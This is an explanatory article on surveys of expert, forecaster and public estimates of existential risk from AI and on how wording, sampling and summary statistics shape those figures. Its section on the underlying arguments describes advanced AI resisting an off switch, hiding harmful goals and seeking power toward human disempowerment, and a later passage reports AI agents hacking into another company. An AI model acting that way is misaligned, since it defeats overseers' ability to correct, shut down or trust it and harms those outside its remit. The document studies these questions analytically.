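# Surveys on the probability of existential risk from AI, and how respondents' familiarity with the subject affects their estimates

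## What is a survey asking when it asks how likely AI is to end humanity?

Existential risk from AI is the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Since 2016, several research groups have asked researchers who publish on AI, AI safety specialists, forecasters with good track records and the general public to estimate that chance as a percentage. A person's estimate is often informally called their p(doom), and well-known people have volunteered figures across almost the whole range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with the view of Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning, that the probability is effectively zero.

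Such figures often refer to different events or time periods, so comparing them requires knowing both. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The same article reports Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction, but gives no date for it. Yampolskiy's 99% is for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction.

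### Extinction, disempowerment and "extremely bad"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. The definition therefore includes catastrophes that humanity survives. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples such as a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, or a nuclear war that leaves a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. The damage has to be permanent. Bostrom counts a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as an endurable disaster, because humanity could eventually recover from it. This requirement makes an existential catastrophe hard to recognise. Greaves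 points out that people living shortly after a takeover could not be certain that it was permanent.

Two questions from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016, show how the event being estimated can differ. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run result, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A separate question, without that assumption, asked about AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

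Human extinction and an "extremely bad" outcome are different events, and either could happen without the other. Suppose that conscious AI systems replace humanity and lead excellent lives. Humans would be extinct, but Greaves notes that this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, and a respondent who agrees would not count it as "extremely bad". Now suppose that a small clique uses obedient AI to rule everyone else forever. Most people would call that extremely bad, but it isn't extinction, and whether it disempowers "the human species" is debatable when a few humans hold all the power. So a person with a single view of the future could consistently give three different percentages for extinction, for extinction or disempowerment, and for an extremely bad outcome. Logic requires only that extinction alone be no likelier than extinction or disempowerment.

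### The arguments that respondents may or may not know

The alignment problem is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend or value. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes it as making sure that artificial agents "want what we want them to want". Developers usually train a system on something they can measure, which can differ from what they intend. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives several small examples. In one, developers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, but it learned to turn the red brick upright and let go. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a larger case, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone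 tumours because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

The control problem is how to keep AI systems that are more capable than people under human control, whatever goals those systems have. Control and alignment are partial substitutes. People could live with a badly aligned system if they could always stop and correct it, and they would rarely need to stop a perfectly aligned one. The obvious solution to the control problem is an off switch, and one of the statements Field asked respondents to rate was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The standard reply is that a sufficiently capable system would foresee the switch and act to prevent its use. People would also first have to notice that something was wrong, which is difficult because the inner workings of current systems are hard to interpret and a system with harmful goals would have a reason to hide them.

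Instrumental convergence is the thesis that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means. A robot can't fetch coffee or make paperclips once it is switched off, so nearly any goal gives it a reason to keep running. Money, computing power, information and keeping its options open also help with nearly any goal. So does preventing anyone from changing its goals, since a machine that no longer aims to make paperclips will make fewer of them. Tarsney groups most of these means under the heading of power.

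One well-known argument joins the three ideas together. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, broke it into six steps, which Thorstad restates. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and that act on plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Building aligned ones is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to deploy.
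4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This grows until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The alignment problem is step 3. People usually support step 4, and part of step 3, with instrumental convergence, the idea that power would help with almost any useful goal. Step 5 fails if people can solve the control problem in time.

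Thorstad thinks a middle step of the argument doesn't follow. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but this doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To establish step 5, a defender of the argument has to show that many agents would pursue power so far, and with so little regard for anything else, that humanity ends up permanently disempowered. Showing that power is useful to most agents isn't enough. Thorstad also put Russell's cancer case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused to give anyone tumours and gave sensible moral reasons. A chatbot's reply to a hypothetical is weak evidence about what a far more capable agent would do, but the gap in the argument doesn't depend on that reply.

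Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but shows that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing the agent's ultimate goals. This limits how predictive the claim is, though it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Both philosophers clearly know the arguments, and neither accepts the whole chain as it stands. Someone can therefore be familiar with an argument without agreeing with it, so any correlation a survey finds between the two is an empirical result. The usual measure of familiarity is also weak, because it relies on self-report. Field had respondents rate each term on a scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well", but did not test whether they could explain it.

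### A percentage with no frequency behind it

A respondent who says AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity is reporting a degree of belief. They are about as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing the one marked ticket from a box of twenty. A life insurer can estimate a customer's chance of dying next year by counting deaths among similar customers, but there is no record of past civilisations that built advanced AI, so nobody can count how many survived.

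Degrees of belief have meaning, and other people can sometimes check them. For example, they can look at all the days on which a weather forecaster gave a 10% chance of rain and see whether it rained on about a tenth of them. They can't check an estimate of the chance that AI will end humanity this way, because there is only one outcome to observe, and if humanity ends, nobody will be left to observe it.

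One way to estimate how likely AI is to end humanity is to pick a reference class, meaning a set of past events that seem similar enough to learn from, and start from how often those events went badly. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of class. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, found that different ways of choosing and combining classes gave starting probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would cause human extinction by 2070. For AI gaining control over the resources that people control now, the range was 5% to 60%, which is one more reason to treat extinction and disempowerment separately.

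Another method is to split the event into steps and multiply. In Carlsmith's original version each step is conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the whole chain is the product of six numbers:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6$$

Someone who gives every step 80% gets 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Someone who gives every step 60% gets just under 5%. Both of them might describe each step as "likely", and they might argue for an hour without finding any single point on which they differ sharply. (The product covers only this one route to catastrophe, by 2070. A person who worries about other routes would have to add something.)

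Many respondents probably do neither. Grace and colleagues estimated that their 2023 questionnaire took about 16 minutes, and it covered many topics besides extinction. An answer given that quickly may sum up years of thought or may be the first round number that felt about right, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

### Opinion and forecast

Suppose a survey finds that the median researcher answers 5%. "Researchers think the chance is 5%" is then a report of opinion, which can be accurate even if every one of those researchers is wrong. Concluding from the survey that the chance is 5% means making a forecast about AI and the world, and that requires the further premise that these researchers are good at judging this kind of thing.

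Surveying more people gives a more precise estimate of what respondents believe, but it doesn't make those beliefs more accurate. Grace and colleagues make a similar point about their results on when machines will outperform people. The confidence band around the average forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, not because respondents agreed more. They also write that AI experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", though they defend the predictions as one important piece of evidence. Headlines tend to turn "scientists give a 5% chance" into "there is a 5% chance".

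### Who ends up in the sample

Even as a report of opinion, a survey is only as reliable as its sample. For a random sample, surveyors pick people at random from a list of the whole population of interest. For an invited sample, they choose whom to contact. In a self-selected sample, people volunteer, for example by responding to an open link on a forum.

Real surveys combine selection by the surveyor with self-selection by the recipients. For the 2022 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues emailed a random half of the people who had published at two large machine-learning conferences in the previous year. In 2023 they emailed every author from six publication venues for whom they could find an address. Recipients in both years then decided whether to respond. Field wrote mainly to conference authors, but also to about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers on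 a fellowship in Cambridge, so the invitation list depended partly on one person's network.

A survey has nonresponse bias if the people who answer hold different opinions from those who ignored the invitation. Neither inviting people at random nor using a larger sample prevents this.

### Median and mean

Surveyors then have to summarize the answers in one number. Suppose ten respondents answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 50 and 90%. The median is the middle of the ordered list, here halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, which is 5%. The mean is the sum divided by ten, which is 17.4%. Nobody gave an answer between 10% and 50%, and the mean is as high as it is because the two highest answers supply 140 of the 174 points in the sum.

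If the most worried respondent says 20% instead of 90%, the mean falls to 10.4% and the median doesn't change. The median therefore describes a typical respondent better, but it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried respondents are. Some reports also give the share of respondents above a threshold. The exact wording of the threshold matters, because four of these ten people put the risk at "at least 10%" and two put it at "more than 10%".

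### Four groups, and no obvious experts

AI researchers, meaning people who publish or work in AI or machine learning generally, know the technology first-hand. But the question also involves politics, economics and how institutions behave under pressure. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research but not in forecasting it. Skill at building AI also does not make someone an expert in its dangers. Field quotes Yampolskiy's comparison with software developers, who are not necessarily cybersecurity specialists.

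AI safety specialists, whose work is reducing risks from advanced AI, have usually spent the most time on the arguments. Many of them also chose the job because they already found the arguments convincing, which makes it hard to say how much of their concern comes from what they have since learned. (The philosophers who have taken the argument apart step by step, some of them sceptics, need not fall into either group.)

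Superforecasters are the only one of the four groups chosen for their record of accurate forecasts. They earned that record on short-range questions, whose outcomes were known soon enough to score the forecasts. It is an open question whether their skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away.

The public has no special knowledge of any of this, so its answers are not a reliable forecast. They are still worth collecting, mainly because they show what people believe and might vote for.

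## What have researchers, safety specialists, forecasters and the public answered?

Superforecasters typically put the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 well below 1%. AI researchers typically answer 5% or 10%, and AI safety specialists around 25%. The superforecasters estimated extinction alone, while the researchers and safety specialists also counted outcomes such as permanent disempowerment, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Recent national polls of the public mostly offer answer choices in words instead of percentages, which makes their results easy to misread.

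### AI researchers

The largest of the four ESPAI rounds took place in October 2023 and had 2,778 respondents. Grace and colleagues published the results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025. In a question that had no specified time frame, 2,704 respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes. They gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a median of 5% and a mean of 9%, and 38% gave it at least 10%.

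Most of the same people were hopeful overall. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists a mean of 23% for "extremely good" outcomes and 29% for those that are good on balance, so respondents on average gave good outcomes slightly more than half of the probability. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of those optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good one at least 5%. Many AI researchers could therefore be accurately described as both optimistic and worried about extinction.

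The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016, when 352 researchers took part in the survey, and in 2022, when 738 took part and 559 answered this question. The median for an extremely good outcome halved between those two surveys, from 20% to 10%, so the typical researcher became less hopeful but no more afraid of the worst case. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. These estimates fell even though researchers had come to expect very capable AI sooner. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the date by which researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at everything moved from 2060 to 2047.

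Small movements in these medians may not mean much. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues offered the same range of outcomes to authors from the two conferences that ESPAI drew on in 2022. As Grace and colleagues report, those 524 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a median of only 2%, although the ESPAI rounds before and after both found 5%. (Michael and colleagues put a vaguer question to 327 computational linguistics researchers in 2022, and 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.)

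#### The fourth survey

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth ESPAI, which ran in December 2024. The results came out in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at the same six venues as before. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

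The fourth survey's main result was a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the probability of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5% and 16.2% in 2023. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives the same median and a rounded mean of 18%.

The doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 probably reflects a small change of opinion. People who estimate something this uncertain tend to pick round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median can stay at one of them for years and then jump to the next. In 2023, 47% of respondents to this question gave at least 10%, so the median was below 10%. In 2024, the share was 51% across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts used. (Pooling the three versions in 2023 also gives about 47%.) An increase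 of four or five percentage points was therefore enough to double the median, because it raised the share above half. The mean rose by about two points, which also suggests a modest shift, and some of that shift could come from a different set of people choosing to reply.

The answers were also widely spread. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the December 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25%. Roughly a quarter of researchers therefore answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". Researchers do disagree about the size of the risk, but about three quarters of respondents gave at least 1%, so those who consider it practically zero are in a minority.

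They were just as divided about how fast AI should advance. Portfolio reports that 34% would feel most optimistic if global progress over the next five years were faster than now, 34% if slower, and 29% if it stayed at its current speed. Their estimate of when machines will have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved again, to 2042.

All of these answers predate the AI incidents of summer 2026. The technology publication Cybernews ran a newer but far smaller survey, questioning 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. The Romanian technology site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and only 7.8% found it not at all plausible. These figures can't extend the ESPAI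 series, because someone can find a major risk plausible while giving it a 2% chance of ending in disaster. Cybernews also asked about AI's overall effect on humanity, and 9.7% expected it to be extremely negative. This is a share of respondents, so its closeness to ESPAI's mean of 9% for extremely bad outcomes is coincidental. ESPAI's figure is the average probability that respondents assigned to such outcomes, including respondents who expect things to go well.

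### AI safety specialists

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, sent a two-question survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that each of two causes would make the overall value of the future drastically lower than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for too little technical safety research and 30% for AI systems that don't pursue what the people deploying them intended.

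A commenter on the forum post *existential risk from ai survey results* had expected lower numbers. The commenter compared the survey's results with roughly 15 earlier estimates and found that they ranked about fourth highest. The commenter had also correctly predicted that people at MIRI would give much higher estimates than everyone else. With only 44 respondents, a few more or fewer people from one organisation could noticeably change the result.

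A newer survey dates from February 2026, before that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers from the existential risk and AI safety communities. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to make their answers public. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The median year by which they gave artificial general intelligence a 50% chance of existing was 2033.

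The difference between the 2021 medians and the 2026 one is not evidence of a trend, because the questions differed. Bensinger's 2021 questions covered any future drastically worse than it could have been, including some in which people survive and stay in charge but achieve very little. They also were about specific causes and had no end date.

The summit survey and the December 2024 ESPAI are easier to compare, because both asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median estimate was 25% among summit attendees and 10% among the researchers. The two groups may disagree by more than that suggests, because the summit question covered only the years before 2100, while the ESPAI question had no time limit. Without that limit, each attendee's estimate would have to be at least as high.

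People who attended a Harvard event on AI existential risk were more worried than the specialists. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%.

Individual specialists' estimates vary widely. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with current and former employees of the leading AI companies, and SMARTmania reports two of their estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more, a number he considers absurdly high.

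Some experts on AI risk have estimated the chance of disasters less severe than existential ones, and readers can easily confuse the two kinds of estimate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the views of 272 experts, of whom 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years and nine worked at a frontier AI company. It used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings over several rounds and revise them after reading one another's reasons. According to *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an article in the Australian trade publication IDM, the experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

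The study counted as a catastrophe anything that causes more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Its 10% chance within about five years is therefore not necessarily more alarming than the summit attendees' 25% by 2100. A very expensive cyberattack could meet the study's definition without killing anyone, so an expert could give a high answer and still think that AI has almost no chance of ending humanity.

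### Forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with superforecasters and subject experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams. They could revise their forecasts throughout. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for many decades, participants also predicted what other participants would say, and the organisers could check those predictions immediately. Extinction was defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive.

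Grace and colleagues list each group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, with 95% intervals:

- 88 superforecasters gave 0.38% (0.10% to 0.75%).
- AI experts gave 3% (0.49% to 10%).
- Experts on nuclear and biological risks gave 2% (1% to 4.03%).
- 15 experts on existential risk in general gave 4.75% (1.9% to 14%).

The AI, nuclear and biological experts numbered 59 in total, so the 3% comes from fewer people than that.

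Every group estimated the same event with the same deadline, so differences in the question can't explain the gaps between groups, though they could explain gaps between the tournament and ESPAI. The median is about eight times as high among AI experts as among superforecasters, and more than twelve times as high among general existential risk experts. The intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples at random from the respondents and measures how much the median varies. The intervals for superforecasters and AI experts overlap slightly, between 0.49% and 0.75%, so with this few AI experts the factor of eight is rough. The intervals for superforecasters and general existential risk experts don't overlap.

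People who cite the tournament sometimes give only one of these numbers. IDM, for example, writes that the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century "near 3 per cent". That matches the AI experts' median, but IDM doesn't mention the superforecasters' number, which was about one eighth as large.

The tournament's AI experts also gave a lower median than the AI researchers who answered ESPAI in 2023, 3% against 5%. The two groups may still agree, because the tournament left out disempowerment and everything after 2100, and anyone who thinks either is possible should give a lower estimate when both are excluded.

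Since then the institute has set up a standing group of forecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Some of its newer questions concern harms that would be observable within a couple of decades. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports, for instance, that experts see a roughly 25% chance that two of the world's eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That would be a disaster, but not an existential catastrophe unless it became global and permanent, so we can't use the 25% to update the tournament's extinction figures. Its advantage over those figures is that people will be able to compare it with what happened.

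### The public

In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults, on behalf of Yahoo News, how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said it was somewhat or very likely, and 63% said the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. Yet 85% of those who had used AI chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful.

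If "likely" always meant a probability above 50%, the typical American would be more pessimistic than the typical attendee of the Summit on Existential Security. Some respondents may be that pessimistic. Others may use "somewhat likely" for any chance big enough to worry about, which for the end of humanity might be 5%, and readers can't tell from the poll which respondents meant which.

#### Polls after the summer of 2026

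Several pollsters returned to the subject in September 2026, during heavy news coverage of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI had hacked into another company over the summer. It also reports that in early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the top AI companies were gambling with humanity's future, and Evan Hubinger posted his estimate of the risk, which was over 10%.

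The London research firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to *Poll* (2026), from the conservative American news outlet TheBlaze, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity: 17% said it would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk, and 26% saw a moderate risk.

The Politico poll's 63% and the 53% in the Yahoo poll a year earlier are poor evidence of whether fear rose or fell. The 63% includes everyone who chose "moderate risk", and it is unclear how those people would have answered Yahoo's question. A person who sees a moderate risk of a house fire doesn't usually think a fire is likely. If the "moderate risk" answers are counted, fear appears to have risen by ten points. Without them, the Politico figure is 37%, and fear appears to have fallen by 16 points.

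YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a better comparison over time. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By 2026 the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. The rise took place over three years, so the events of summer 2026 can explain at most part of it.

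The Politico poll shows a gap in the same direction. Adding the three answers that indicate at least a moderate risk gives 72% on the left and 61% on the right. TheBlaze instead stresses how close the two political sides are, and 17% of each did choose "almost certainly".

Other September polls asked about worry or policy:

- CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow AI development but not stop it.
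- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others.
- The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, according to Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ*, from a Russian news agency. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said that AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

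A person can want slower AI development because of jobs or data centres without thinking about extinction. The Quinnipiac question does mention survival, but it measures concern, and people may be very concerned about something they consider improbable.

The public worries more about AI than experts do, even though on average it expects slower progress. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel compared. It also cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

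#### Who thinks of AI without a prompt?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, measures awareness instead of belief. It asks people an open question about what could cause human extinction and counts how many mention AI. The share was 7%, 12%, 15% and 24% in successive surveys.

Other surveys ask whether people agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, 70% of US voters agreed, and in 2024 about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did.

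Judgements of likelihood, unprompted mentions of AI and agreement on priority depend on different things, so one can't be converted into another. For example, awareness of 24% doesn't show that the public puts the risk lower than polls with majorities suggest. A judgement of likelihood depends on the probability someone has in mind and which word they attach to it. Whether they mention AI in response to an open question depends on which dangers come to mind first. Their view on priorities depends on how bad the outcome would be, what else needs attention, and whether they think governments could do anything useful.

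If everybody in a country thought AI had a 2% chance of causing human extinction, a poll on likelihood would find that almost nobody considered extinction likely. A poll on priorities might find nearly everybody in favour of action, since a 2% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. The share of people naming AI in response to the open question could be almost any number, depending on that week's news. Most might name pandemics if the news were full of a new virus, or AI if it were full of rogue AI agents.

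If everybody's estimate then rose tenfold, to 20%, the results of those two polls might stay the same. Support for making AI a global priority might not change because it was already close to its ceiling. Unprompted mentions of AI might not change either, if people considered nuclear war even more likely.

For the same reason, the rise from 7% to 24% in unprompted mentions shows that AI now comes to mind for more than three times as many people, not that anyone's estimate tripled. The Harvard students' lower support for making AI a global priority also doesn't show that they think extinction is less likely than voters do. A student could think the risk is high but still put climate change first, or doubt that a global effort would work.

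The pattern is similar among researchers. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Yet half of ESPAI's respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance when asked about it directly. The two studies used different samples and methods, so they are only loosely comparable. But their results don't contradict each other, because someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe in the distant future may well worry more about deepfakes this year.

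### The main estimates side by side

For researchers, specialists and forecasters, the percentages in the last column are probabilities that respondents gave. For the public they are shares of people.

| Group and survey | When | Respondents | Event and deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, ESPAI | 2016 | 352 in the whole survey | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome if machines outperform people at every task, no deadline | Median 5% |
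| AI researchers, ESPAI | June–August 2022 | 559 | Same | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| AI researchers, ESPAI | October 2023 | 2,704 | Same | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| AI researchers, ESPAI | October 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, ESPAI | December 2024 | 1,580 in the whole survey | Same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
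| AI safety specialists, Bensinger | 2021 | 44 | Future drastically less valuable than it could have been, two possible causes, no deadline | Medians 20% and 30% |
| AI safety specialists, summit attendees | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Superforecasters, tournament | 2022 | 88 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, tournament | 2022 | Fewer than 59 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
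| General existential risk experts, tournament | 2022 | 15 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 4.75% |
| US adults, Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 | AI destroys humanity | 53% say somewhat or very likely |
| US adults, Politico/Public First | September 2026 | 2,064 | AI destroys humanity | 17% say almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |

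## How much does the wording of the question change the answer?

AI researchers' median answer to a question about extinction varied between 5% and 10% when AI Impacts changed a few words. In another team's survey, college graduates' answers changed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they had to write down their number. Surveyors can also change what an answer means without changing anyone's opinion, for instance by lowering the threshold for a "catastrophe" or asking people to assume that nobody regulates AI.

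### Three versions of the extinction question

In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. About half got the general version, which asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The loss-of-control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version added "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

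| Version | Respondents | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 41% |

(In their main text Grace and colleagues describe the last column as the share who gave "greater than" 10%, but they label the chart of the same results "10% or higher". The chart must be right. If 51% had answered above 10% in the loss-of-control version, its median would be above 10% too.)

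Adding a deadline can't make an event more likely, so it makes sense that the 100-year version has a lower share than the general one. The loss-of-control result is odd because answers to the general version should be at least as high. If humanity dies out because it couldn't control its AI systems, then AI advances caused its extinction, so the general version covers every outcome in the loss-of-control version and more.

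No individual contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. Random assignment also means that the groups should be alike apart from luck. Luck could account for the oddity, though. The standard error of the difference between 47% and 51% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.47 \times 0.53}{1321} + \frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{661}} \approx 0.024$$

or 2.4 percentage points, which makes the four-point gap about 1.7 standard errors. If the two wordings had the same effect, a gap at least that large would still turn up about one time in eleven. The medians look further apart than that only because the two shares fall on either side of 50%.

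The medians in the 2022 survey were also 5% for the general version and 10% for the loss-of-control version, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the difference. However, only 149 people answered the general version and 162 the loss-of-control version.

If the wording did raise the answers, random assignment doesn't show why. Naming a cause may make the event easier to imagine. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. Alternatively, some respondents may have thought they were being asked how likely extinction is if people can't control advanced AI. That probability could easily be higher than the one Grace and colleagues wanted. AI Impacts asks test respondents to think aloud when it develops its questions, and the same technique could show how common this reading is.

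The oddity affects what people can infer from the results. In October 2025 Katja Grace, who has led every round of the survey, answered its critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Some had noticed that only about a quarter of respondents answered the 100-year version and concluded that few people had answered any question about extinction. Grace points out that about 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions. She also argues that the narrower versions set a minimum for the general risk, because if the median researcher sees a 5% chance within 100 years, the median for all time must be at least 5%.

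Grace's conclusion that the median is at least 5% would follow if researchers' answers were consistent across versions of the question. But the same reasoning applied to the loss-of-control version implies a median of at least 10% for the general risk, and the researchers asked about the general risk gave a median of 5%. Grace's conclusion still holds because that direct answer was also 5%, but combining the versions isn't a reliable way to derive a more exact figure.

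#### The same people, asked to divide 100%

Every respondent had also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes. The median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%, the same as for the general version of the question, but the mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general version.

Part of the difference may come from the events, since "extremely bad" and "extinction or disempowerment" don't cover exactly the same futures. The answer format may matter too. Respondents who divide 100% among five outcomes have to consider all five, and giving 60% to the worst leaves only 40% for the other four, whereas respondents who enter a single probability don't have to weigh it against the alternatives. Having to divide the total would mainly lower the high answers, which reduces the mean without moving the median.

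Grace and colleagues took the similar medians as a hint that most of the extremely bad futures respondents had in mind involved extinction or permanent disempowerment. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace is more doubtful that respondents were thinking of extinction itself, because some wrote in comments about other risks and, in her experience, AI researchers often worry more about those. None of the four ESPAI questions is about extinction alone, so a headline such as "a 5% risk of extinction" would misreport the results.

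Some changes of wording have no visible effect. In 2023, half of the respondents asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research saw a definition with an extra example, about reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' answers, 1,329 in total, were statistically indistinguishable, although critics of the field might expect the mention of a familiar, present-day problem to make safety research more popular.

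### Percentages and "1 in X"

Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 tournament of superforecasters and experts, also asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. One group answered in percentages. Another first saw the odds of rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that the second group's estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower.

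Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, which is the gap between 5% and 1 in 20 million. A government would presumably treat AI as an emergency if it believed the first estimate, but could reasonably ignore the risk if it believed the second.

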